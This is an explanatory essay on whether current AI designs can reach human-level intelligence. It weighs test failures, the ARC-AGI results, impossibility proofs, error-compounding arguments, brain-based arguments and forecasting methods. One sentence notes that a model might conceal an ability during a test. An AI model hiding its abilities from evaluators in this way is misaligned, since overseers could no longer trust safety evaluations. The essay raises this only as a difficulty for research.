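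A success can also mislead if the answer is easy to guess. Another user asked about four plates with two cookies each and needed 20 tries to get the answer eight. Picking at random from ten small numbers would give an 88% chance of getting the right one within 20 tries.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) argued that prompting is a poor way to do this, because a prompt may not make the task clear to the model. Fine-tuning on examples of the task is fairer, nost argued, just as putting food at the end of a maze gives a mouse a reason to solve it. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-3 with prompts did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either the extra size had added very little, or prompting failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do.

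Yet in the same post, nost predicted that larger language models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Nost no longer fully endorsed all of the draft by the time it was published. The gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad are hard to reconcile with that prediction. Someone who understands that tests understate what today's models can do may still misjudge the next ones, because developers may train them differently.

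### When failure becomes evidence

Suppose there is an even chance that a model has some ability. If it does, a careful attempt at elicitation has a 50% chance of revealing it, and a casual prompt has a 10% chance. After three careful attempts fail independently, the probability that the model has the ability drops to 11%. After three casual prompts fail independently, it is still 42%, and reaching 11% takes 20 such failures. Running the same casual prompt 20 times at temperature zero counts as only one failure, which leaves the probability at 47%.

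Failures are stronger evidence against a design when the testers put in serious effort and used different methods. Ten prompts by the same person may share a flaw, while fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning are likely to fail for different reasons. If scores have stayed flat while models grew a hundredfold, making them larger in the same way probably won't help much, but the flat scores are little evidence about whether other kinds of change would.

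Even well-designed tests leave a margin of doubt. It takes 299 failures in a row to show that a system's success rate is below 1%, the same number of successes needed to show that a system is 99% reliable. The same doubt applies to a pilot sample of ten alignment papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). None of the ten cited an independent check of its central claim, but the true share of papers in the field that do could still be as high as 28%.

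Navaie argues more broadly that most AI researchers only have to show that a system can do something, and one good demonstration can be enough. Safety researchers often have to show that nobody can make a system do something, which is harder because no finite set of tests covers every possible input and a model might conceal an ability during a test.

### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to test whether a system could adapt to an unfamiliar task instead of recalling a familiar one.

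Language models did very badly on the ARC-AGI puzzles for years. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Simple programs that tried large numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier, so the puzzles weren't beyond machines. The language models' failure was fairly strong evidence against their design, because they had grown enormously over four years and their scores had hardly moved.

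In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles at an estimated $26 per puzzle. A run using far more computation scored 87.5% and cost about $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version trained without those puzzles, so nobody outside OpenAI knew how much they had helped.

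ARC Prize was already preparing a harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. Early tests suggested that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95%. By 2026, the best systems had passed 90% on that version too, and a model reached a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in a favourable harness.

Chollet didn't take the o3 result as a refutation. He wrote that making GPT-style models larger had failed, and that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything". In his view, earlier models retrieved small programs they had memorised, while o3 combined such programs into new ones. He thought o3 did this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, perhaps as AlphaZero searches through moves, and using a second model to judge the chains. He acknowledged that this was speculation.

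Others described o3 as much closer to an ordinary language model. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese, who called o1 "just an LLM trained with RL" and said o3 came from scaling up that reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI also thought both systems could be a single language model generating text in the usual way. A month later, DeepSeek's R1 showed that a model built this way could match o1.

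According to ARC Prize's token counts, the cheaper run used 33.5 million tokens for six attempts at each of 100 puzzles, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The expensive run made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, again averaging about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The extra attempts added 12 points. With only six attempts, o3 was already about 71 points ahead of GPT-4o, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than a very large number of attempts. Long reasoning and practice on the training puzzles are the obvious candidates. The token counts don't show whether o3 also searched within each attempt.

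No public evidence shows that o3's network had a new structure, so "architecture is everything" is at best a loose description. The known changes were in training and at run time, which are still part of the system design. Chollet was probably right that a larger GPT-4 trained in the old way wouldn't have scored 75%. Before o3 appeared, he had also recommended combining neural networks with a search for programs, so his reply wasn't entirely an afterthought.

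But his description of language models as an off-ramp was much broader and also covered o3. He also wrote that o3 depended on human-labelled examples of reasoning, but R1-Zero soon learned to reason without any. The evidence up to 2024 supported the narrow claim that larger models of the same kind would keep failing. The wider claim is testable only if a critic says in advance which changes would still leave a system in the criticised group, because otherwise any success can be called an exception.

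### What Minsky and Papert proved

A proof that a design can't do something doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to make it work. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about a simple kind of neural network called a perceptron. A perceptron adds up weighted pieces of evidence and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. In the simplest case, the pieces of evidence are the inputs themselves.

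Such a perceptron can't compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$, it would have to satisfy

$$w_1 > \theta, \quad w_2 > \theta, \quad 0 \le \theta, \quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta.$$

The first two conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ isn't negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the last condition. No suitable weights exist, so more data or better training can't help.

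The book's more general results covered perceptrons that take their input from fixed detectors, each of which covers part of an image. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black pixels is odd only if at least one detector covers every pixel. To tell whether a shape is connected, it needs detectors that cover more pixels as the image grows.

A second layer of adjustable units is enough to compute XOR. One hidden unit fires if at least one input is 1, another fires if both are, and the output fires if the first does and the second doesn't. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more. They suspected that extending their work to such networks would be "sterile", but they called this an intuitive judgement and asked for research to confirm or reject it. Many readers took their book as a case against neural networks in general, and historians still disagree about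 how much it damaged the field. Researchers later learned to train multi-layer networks, and the theorems remained true of the devices Minsky and Papert had described.

### A rule missing from the training data

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) also uses XOR, in an experiment designed to find a counterexample to the claim that transformers can only interpolate, meaning that they predict new cases from similar examples. If this were true of every transformer, their training data would set a firm limit on what they could do.

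The task is to predict how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes over time. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray, of the company Kortical, never trained the model directly on the outcome of one of them. Changing any single cell reverses the outcome, so a model that guessed from the three most similar patterns would get the hidden one wrong.

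A predictor that relies on similarity gives more weight to closer patterns. Let $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge w_3 \ge 0$ be its weights for patterns that differ from the hidden one in one, two and three cells. The total support for the right answer is

$$-3w_1 + 3w_2 - w_3,$$

which can't be positive. The predictor therefore gets the answer wrong or, at best, ends in a tie.

Gray's two-layer transformer had to predict four consecutive time steps, using its own predictions as input for the next step. A wrong guess about the hidden pattern caused errors in later cells, which training penalised. In 80 short training runs that covered all eight patterns, it learned the missing outcome 8 times. In 60 longer runs on patterns where it had failed at first, it succeeded 47 times. On a related rule, a model trained to predict only one step ahead did no better on the hidden patterns than if it had always given their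 most common outcome.

One success is enough to refute a claim about all transformers, and this one appears to be genuine. However, the training data contained the answer indirectly, because Gray found that two time steps always provided enough equations to work out the missing outcome. The network was also tiny, and developers don't usually train language models by feeding blended predictions back in this way. In a second test with more ordinary training, the model had to infer a combination of two arithmetic and logical operations that was missing from its examples. It was right 28% to 73% of the time on the four combinations Gray studied most closely. Gray says neither test shows whether large language models learn unseen rules in practice.

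The hidden pattern is also a small example of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Without the later time steps, two complete rules fit the seven known outcomes equally well. If both are equally likely, every way of guessing the eighth is right half the time. The theorems show that, averaged over all possible rules, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. They apply to all designs equally, so they can't rule out one in favour of another, though people sometimes cite them as a limit on AI. They also assume that every rule is equally likely, whereas real tasks have regularities that a design can exploit.

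### One pass or many steps

Other proofs concern how much a transformer can compute before it answers. They show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC0 if it answers in one pass. TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth, where the number of components grows at most polynomially with the input length and a component can check whether enough of its inputs are 1.

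A network with a fixed number of layers processes every input in the same number of sequential stages, whether the input has ten words or ten thousand. Suppose someone lists a long series of swaps between five cups and asks for their final order. The obvious method is to do the swaps one after another, but a long enough list has more swaps than the network has stages. Most theorists believe that no circuit in TC0 can solve this problem for lists of every length.

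Nobody has proved that, though. The cup problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1, and researchers still don't know whether NC1 is larger than TC0. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, says that tasks of this kind are provably impossible in one pass, but theorists have proved this only on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

Writing intermediate steps removes the limit, because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. A model can write down the order of the cups after every swap, which makes each step easy. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers, so over 10,000 tokens its computation can pass through 610,000 layers in sequence. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, a transformer with the right weights can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in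 polynomial time. Training may still fail to find those weights, as it did in most of Gray's short runs.

### A fixed limit on reasoning depth?

Guo's main claim is that written reasoning has a limit of its own. Beyond a certain depth, the "Deterministic Horizon", accuracy is supposed to collapse, and no amount of fine-tuning can prevent it. Guo argues that a network can carry only so much information from one step to the next, and that small errors grow along the way. In tests of twelve models on addition, logical proofs and grid navigation, the thesis puts the horizon between 19 and 31 steps. It fits the results with

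$$d^* \approx 2.74 \, \ln L \, \sqrt{\ln d},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width of the network.

The experiments can't confirm the theorem because they measure depth differently. The theorem defines depth as the number of generated tokens multiplied by the number of layers, while the experiments count digits, proof steps or moves on a grid. Llama-2 7B, for example, has 32 layers and a reported horizon of about 27, so by the theorem's definition it would pass its horizon with the first token.

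The formula also doesn't reproduce most of the predictions listed beside it. It gives 27.4 for Llama-2 7B, which matches the thesis. For GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and a width of 768, it gives 17.5, but the thesis lists 19.5, which is within the measured range of 19 to 20.

The claim about fine-tuning has weak experimental support too. At a depth of 40, the theorem allows accuracy up to about 68%, plus a term of unspecified size. In the experiment, fine-tuning recovered only 3.2 percentage points of the lost accuracy, which is consistent with the theorem, but a far larger recovery would be too. A related bound in the thesis allows plans of up to 89 steps on a block-stacking task, where the models managed fewer than two.

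All twelve models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and none was trained with the large-scale reinforcement learning that made o1 and R1 good at long reasoning. The derivation also assumes that errors only accumulate, but reasoning models can correct some of their mistakes.

Guo exempts systems that use tools or change the architecture from the theorem, and the thesis advises handing long, exact calculations to a conventional program. That advice is sensible even if the theorem is wrong. Guo reports that reasoning models solved 24% to 37% of 300 software tasks that require tracking changes across several files, while systems with external tools solved 86% to 94% at about a third of the cost. If those figures are correct, the supposed limit applies to the network alone and matters much less for the whole system.

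### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models also treats errors as permanent. On a slide from March 2024, LeCun (2024) wrote $e$ for the probability that a token takes an answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

A system with a 1% error rate per step completes 100 steps successfully 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. Halving the error rate only doubles the number of steps it can complete with the same reliability. LeCun concluded that language models that write one token after another "are doomed", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

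Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct. It is less clear that errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview.

Dropping that assumption alone can change the answer. Suppose a system never makes an error on 90% of tasks and has a 10% error rate per step on the rest. Its average error rate at the first step is still 1%, but it completes 90% of 1,000-step tasks instead of 0.004%.

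Errors don't have to be permanent either. As *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* describes, a language model calculates the probabilities for each token afresh from the text so far, including any earlier mistake, so it may be able to correct that mistake. If the mistake was only in the model's working, the final answer can still be right. By LeCun's definition, such a mistake never took the answer outside the correct set, so $e$ should count only errors that the system doesn't repair. That rate may be far below 1%.

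The next table assumes that a system checks every step and redoes it when the check finds an error. Each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the check never rejects correct work.

| Errors the check catches | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 36% |

Errors still compound when a check is imperfect, but each tenfold reduction in missed errors lets the system take about ten times as many steps before failing. If the system can also repair errors it missed earlier, its success rate may stop falling as tasks get longer. For example, a system with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a 10% chance of recovering at each step once it has, will be on track about 91% of the time, however long the task is.

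Where a system checks its work also affects how many steps it needs. With a perfect check only at the end, a 1,000-step task would need about 23,000 complete attempts on average, or 23 million steps. Checking after every 100 steps and repeating only the blocks that fail cuts this to about 2,700 steps.

These calculations depend on a reliable check, and a model that reviews its own work may miss the same error twice. Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are also irreversible. LeCun's formula is a reasonable approximation when the system can't detect or undo its mistakes.

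One supporter of LeCun's argument thought that teaching models to recover from their mistakes would take a collection of those mistakes, with corrections, many times larger than the internet. Reinforcement learning automatically supplies some practice at recovering, because the model learns from its own attempts. Models trained this way, such as o1 and R1, still write one token after another, which is the feature LeCun blamed, though a critic could call the change in training a major redesign.

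This argument doesn't settle his other objections. In a debate reported by The Decoder, he said that language models lack a fundamental understanding of physical reality.

### Changing a premise

Each of these proofs limits what can be done by a precisely defined class of designs, such as single-layer perceptrons, one-pass transformers or systems that can't correct errors. Designers got past these limits by using designs outside the class. They added a layer, let the model write out its intermediate steps, or gave it a way to check the result. A proof can help designers by showing which assumption they have to change.

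Some proofs apply to every design. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This limit applies to transformers, their rivals and any combination of them, so it gives no reason to prefer one design to another. Most commercial tasks also don't require solving the problem for every program and input.

Changing a premise can also make a system too slow for its task. A reasoning model can escape the one-pass limit by writing thousands of tokens, but a system that has to respond within a hundredth of a second has no time to do so. The limit still restricts what its developers can build, even though a team whose system can take longer to respond could get around it.

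## How should a forecast allow for routes not yet taken?

Somebody has already described or built every design considered so far. A forecast of when AI will match people also has to allow for designs nobody has thought of yet, and the best evidence about those is the human brain. It learns languages, proves theorems and runs companies, so at least one physical system can do all of these things. Forecasters disagree about how much follows from that.

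### A general learner in a small genome

The boldest argument comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) starts from the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Neuroscientists disagree about how the cortex works, so he adds a second argument that doesn't depend on the answer. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in our genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design.

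He concludes from this that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. He thinks developers compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering, but that no amount of either will be enough.

The genome limits how much evolution could have written into the brain. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which leaves at most 0.00006 bits for each. The genome therefore can't encode everything an adult knows, only how to grow a brain and how that brain should learn.

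But this doesn't show that the brain's design is simpler than a language model's, because the recipe for a language model is short too. A comment below Byrnes's post points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models. Thirty pages take up about 100 kilobytes, thousands of times less than the genome. The billions of numbers in a trained model are learned, like the connections in an adult brain. So the genome sets a loose upper limit on how complicated a general learner has to be.

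The claim that a better design would also be far cheaper depends on a separate guess. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need about a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and a thousandth of that, $2 \times 10^{22}$, would cost $20,000 at $1 per $10^{18}$ operations. Ten H100 chips at their theoretical peak would need 23 days, close to the "couple weeks" he expects training to take. He bases the guess on his opinions about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the post. If he is wrong by a factor of 10,000, the brain is still an existence proof, but training the equivalent would cost $200 million, far too much for a home project.

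### What the brain does and doesn't bound

The evidence on data is stronger. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Even K2-Horizon's first training stage used 15.1 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as much text as a person encounters growing up.

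Sight and sound probably don't explain the gap. Counting them would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent without much of that input.

Larger models learn more from the same data, but on the known curves this can't close the gap either. Chinchilla's scaling law has the form

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

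where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With the best balance between them, the parameter term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. If $N$ became infinite, the parameter term would vanish, and the data term could grow by a factor of $1 + \beta/\alpha$ without raising the error. The model could then manage with less data by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

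Chinchilla's published exponents, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, give a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. A several-thousand-fold gap would remain, so he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

A different curve might not require a different kind of network. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes training extremely large networks at very high learning rates on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. If that worked, the missing route would be a new training procedure within deep learning.

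Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thinks people learn in a better way. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with Patel, he says people learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. This suggests that people have a better general method of learning, even if, as he grants, evolution may have given us a head start in vision and movement. He calls people "a proof that it can be done", but adds that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

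The brain also runs on little power, about 20 watts. Over 18 years it uses some 3,200 kilowatt-hours, roughly what one H100 chip uses in six months.

| Question | What the brain shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is general learning possible? | Yes, in a physical system | Whether computers can do it at an affordable cost |
| How much energy does it take? | About 3,200 kilowatt-hours over 18 years | How much it would take on chips |
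| How much text does it take? | About 200 million words or less | Whether designs unlike the brain could manage with so little |
| How long is the recipe? | At most 0.75 gigabytes | What the recipe is |
| How hard is it to discover? | Almost nothing by itself | How many years of research it would take |

### How hard was the brain to find?

The last row of the table matters most for a forecast. Byrnes responds to the common objection that such a valuable design would already have been found if it existed. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare when people could have made them many years earlier, but he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and that it might still have a short proof.

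He says his strongest reply is the cortex itself, because it shows that researchers have missed important ideas about learning. The cortex does show that there is something to find, but we can't infer from it whether finding it will take five more years or a hundred. Researchers have already studied the brain for decades without being able to reproduce what it does.

The fact that evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence does not by itself show that engineers can produce it too, though some have argued that it does. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain the problem with this inference in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Even if intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, anyone asking the question would live on one of those planets. We would therefore see that evolution had succeeded whether success was likely or nearly impossible. Similar selection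 effects distort the published record, but in this case nobody could ever have seen the failures.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observer selection effect. The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers exist, so it strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist, and the details of Earth's history matter more.

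Some of those details are encouraging. Crows, elephants, dolphins and octopuses evolved fairly sophisticated cognitive abilities along separate lines, so getting that far from simple nervous systems probably didn't take extraordinary luck. The timing of our appearance is also some evidence against a very long series of unlikely steps. Suppose intelligence requires $n$ hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the few planets that complete them all, the share that finish within a fraction $f$ of the habitable period is about $f^n$. We appeared with roughly a fifth of Earth's habitable time left, so $f$ is about 0.8. If there were seven hard steps, $0.8^7$, or 21%, of such planets would finish this early, but if there were a hundred, practically none would.

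The same model makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That gives some support to Byrnes's point about how little had to change. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, though, and one very hard step may have been enough to make that a rare accident. (It might also have evolved only once because the first species to reach it leaves no room for a second.)

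Repeating evolution's search would take too much computation to be a practical alternative. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating all the relevant nervous systems within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform $10^{16}$. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, but nobody knows whether that would reduce the computation by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

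They also mention in a footnote that an early type of nervous system might have taken over a planet and blocked a better type from emerging. They think engineers could get stuck in the same way, though people are better than evolution at abandoning an approach.

### A forecast built on the brain

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains her method. Cotra estimated how much computation the brain performs, then how much training a neural network would need to perform the same amount using the methods of 2020. She assumed this requirement would fall over time as algorithms improved, and worked out when someone could afford the training. Because the estimates were so uncertain, she averaged several of them,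 called "anchors", including one based on all the computation in the history of animal evolution. Her central date was in the 2050s.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecast with what happened next. It uses a review by John Crox, who checked Cotra's numbers and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update against data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute (computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

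About three quarters of that error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. Cotra had assumed that they would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 3.0. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and said that she had done very little research on this part of the forecast.

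When the goal requires such a large increase in effective compute, the forecast date is very sensitive to the yearly growth rate. A $10^{12}$-fold increase takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth per year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's central date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander treats the 2030 forecast as roughly right because it matches what people in the field now expect, which is a weak test. The forecast was clearly wrong about growth rates, but no one can yet say whether it was wrong about the date, because the event hasn't happened. Even correct estimates of growth rates wouldn't show that a network with the brain's level of computation can do what a brain does.

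That link to the brain was also weaker than it looked. Cotra guessed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. According to a comment by David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Alexander's *Open Thread 422*, she based this largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons have little to do with AI, so they would have given almost the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Even at the slow rate of progress Cotra assumed, algorithms would improve about 190-fold over that time, far more than her tenfold margin.

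Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made a different criticism at the time. He thought that if deep learning wouldn't pay off until the 2050s, researchers would probably find another method first. An early date could therefore result from faster progress in deep learning or from another method, and Cotra's forecast allowed only for the first. Alexander thinks this reasoning was sound even though no such method has appeared, because deep learning moved faster than Cotra expected.

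Extending a past trend and then adding an allowance for new methods could count the same progress twice. A trend fitted to the years from 2012 to 2023 already includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues put at a factor of 352, so extending it already allows for another discovery of that size. A separate allowance makes more sense if the trend covers only later years, when the architecture changed less.

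### Are current methods enough?

Some people expect continued scaling of current systems to be enough to reach superhuman AI. Byrnes roughly estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think of language models as being on a smooth path to it. He says most of them would agree, if asked, that important changes to the algorithms might come first, but that they answer every other question as if they expected none.

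OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once claimed that his company knew how to build artificial general intelligence. Fourteen months later, he bet that there was another architecture to find, as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that scaling won't be enough, contrasts the two remarks and takes the change as a sign that insiders are losing faith.

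Altman could believe that a better architecture exists without thinking that the current one will fail. Training compute has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, so a 352-fold improvement equals about four and a half years of that growth. On those figures, a discovery as big as the transformer would bring the goal closer but wouldn't be necessary to reach it. Marcus needs the stronger claim that current systems lack something that more compute can't supply.

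Yann LeCun makes that claim. At Davos in January 2026, he said that we will never reach human-level intelligence "by training LLMs or by training on text only" (Fortune, 2026). He favors world models that are trained on video and other sensory data and can use their predictions to plan. He criticized the industry's bet on language models in ruder terms in a lecture (Brown University, 2026).

Sutskever's position is milder. He told Patel that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He thinks the main thing missing is the ability to generalise as well as people do.

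LeCun's remark at Davos leaves room for a transformer trained on video, but Byrnes rules out language models even with images, reinforcement learning, better tools or anything else added. His claim is therefore easier to refute. His example of what AI can't yet do is to found a company without human help and take it to $1 billion a year in revenue. If a system descended from today's models does that, Byrnes was wrong, but LeCun could reasonably claim to have been right if the system had learned largely from video.

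### How soon could a new method arrive?

Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that a new method for AI need not be far off, although people who think AI needs one often conclude that it must be. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that we should expect something to last about as long again as it already has.

To see where his figures come from, suppose that we are looking at an approach at a random moment in its life. If it is $a$ years old and will last $T$ more years, the fraction of its life that has passed is $a/(a+T)$, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The approach ends within $t$ years if this fraction is at least $a/(a+t)$. The probability of that is

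$$P(T \le t) = 1 - \frac{a}{a+t} = \frac{t}{a+t}.$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important replacement is $3/12$, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. The result depends heavily on how large a change one thinks AI needs. The next table applies the rule to four of the landmarks Alexander lists.

| Replacement as important as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance by the end of 2030 |
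|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning at run time (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 67% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 20% |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 6% |

Alexander considers the middle two rows most relevant. The brain is a network of neurons, so he expects human-level AI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. He reads LeCun and Marcus as objecting mainly to the step from deep learning to language models.

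He then observes that three to five years is about as long as believers in language models expect to wait. But the two estimates aren't equivalent, because the believers think AI will probably arrive within that time, while the rule gives a new method only a 25% chance. A discovery as important as the transformer also might not be enough for human-level AI.

The rule is crude because it uses only an approach's age and assumes that we aren't looking at a special moment in the approach's life. In 2020, when the transformer was three years old, the rule would have given a 67% chance of a replacement by now. None has arrived, unless one counts the hybrids. One miss at those odds is very weak evidence against the rule, and there aren't enough past replacements to test it properly.

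Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than the rule suggests, because far more people work on AI than in 2017 and AI systems may soon help them. He also thinks a new method would spread quickly. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the large data centres now exist. Testing an idea can also take little compute. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 of that era's chips, which he compares to about two of today's. But enough chips don't guarantee that a promising idea will scale, as MiniMax found with linear attention.

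Byrnes expects the new method in "probably 5 to 25 years" and doubts it will take less than five. The rule gives a 38% chance within five years of 2025, when he wrote that. So someone certain that language models will fail can expect a longer wait than Alexander's arithmetic suggests and still think it's urgent to prepare.

How much warning people would get depends on how the new method first appears. Byrnes thinks it will seem unimportant until at most two years before it becomes superhuman. A commenter on his post replies that early versions will be inefficient and will first work on very large clusters, perhaps combined with language models. The commenter estimates from Go programs that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more compute.

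How long a 300-fold increase would take depends on the starting cost. If the first human-level system costs $20,000 to train, 300 times more is $6 million, which a company could spend immediately. If that system already needs the world's largest cluster, the increase would take about four and a half years at the recent rate of growth. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much compute the first working version will need.

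### Combining the routes

A forecast can include both possibilities. Suppose current methods have a 0.40 chance of reaching human-level AI by the end of 2030. For a new method, take the 0.31 from the table and multiply it by 0.5, an invented chance that the method is good enough and that someone scales it up in time. That gives 0.155. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

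$$1 - (1 - 0.40)(1 - 0.155) = 0.49.$$

The two routes probably aren't independent. A war or a chip shortage would slow both, and so would human-level intelligence proving harder to build than expected. Better language models may also help researchers find the new method. These links make the routes more likely to succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than if they were independent.

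However, failure of the current route could make success on another more likely. Alexander argues that companies won't risk a new method while scaling still works, but would try all the proposals they have within months if scaling stopped working.

A new method adds to the forecast only in cases where current methods fail. If $p$ is the chance that current methods succeed and $r$ is the chance that a new one succeeds when they don't, the chance that at least one succeeds is $p + (1-p)r$. In the next table, current methods always have a 0.40 chance of success and the new one always has a 0.155 chance overall.

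| How the routes are related | Chance of the new method if current ones fail | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The new method succeeds only if current ones do | 0 | 0.40 |
| They tend to succeed or fail together | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Independent | 0.155 | 0.49 |
| They never both succeed | 0.26 | 0.56 |

Someone who is certain that current methods will fail should set $p$ to 0. If that doesn't change their view of the new method, their forecast for the end of 2030 is 0.155, about a third of the independent figure. By the end of 2035, the rule gives a 50% chance of a new method, so their forecast rises to 0.25. Someone who believes that AI needs a new method should therefore move their expected date back considerably, but should forecast near zero only if they also have reason to think the method is very hard to find.

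Forecasts in 2026 rarely separate the routes like this. Crox's date of 2030 comes from extending the growth of effective compute, so it covers a new method only if the method's benefits fit the same trend. According to Fortune, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects human-level AI in "five to 10 years", but that range doesn't show how much he relies on current methods. Alexander puts the usual range at the late 2020s to the 2040s and says later dates come mainly from people who expect the current approach to fail.

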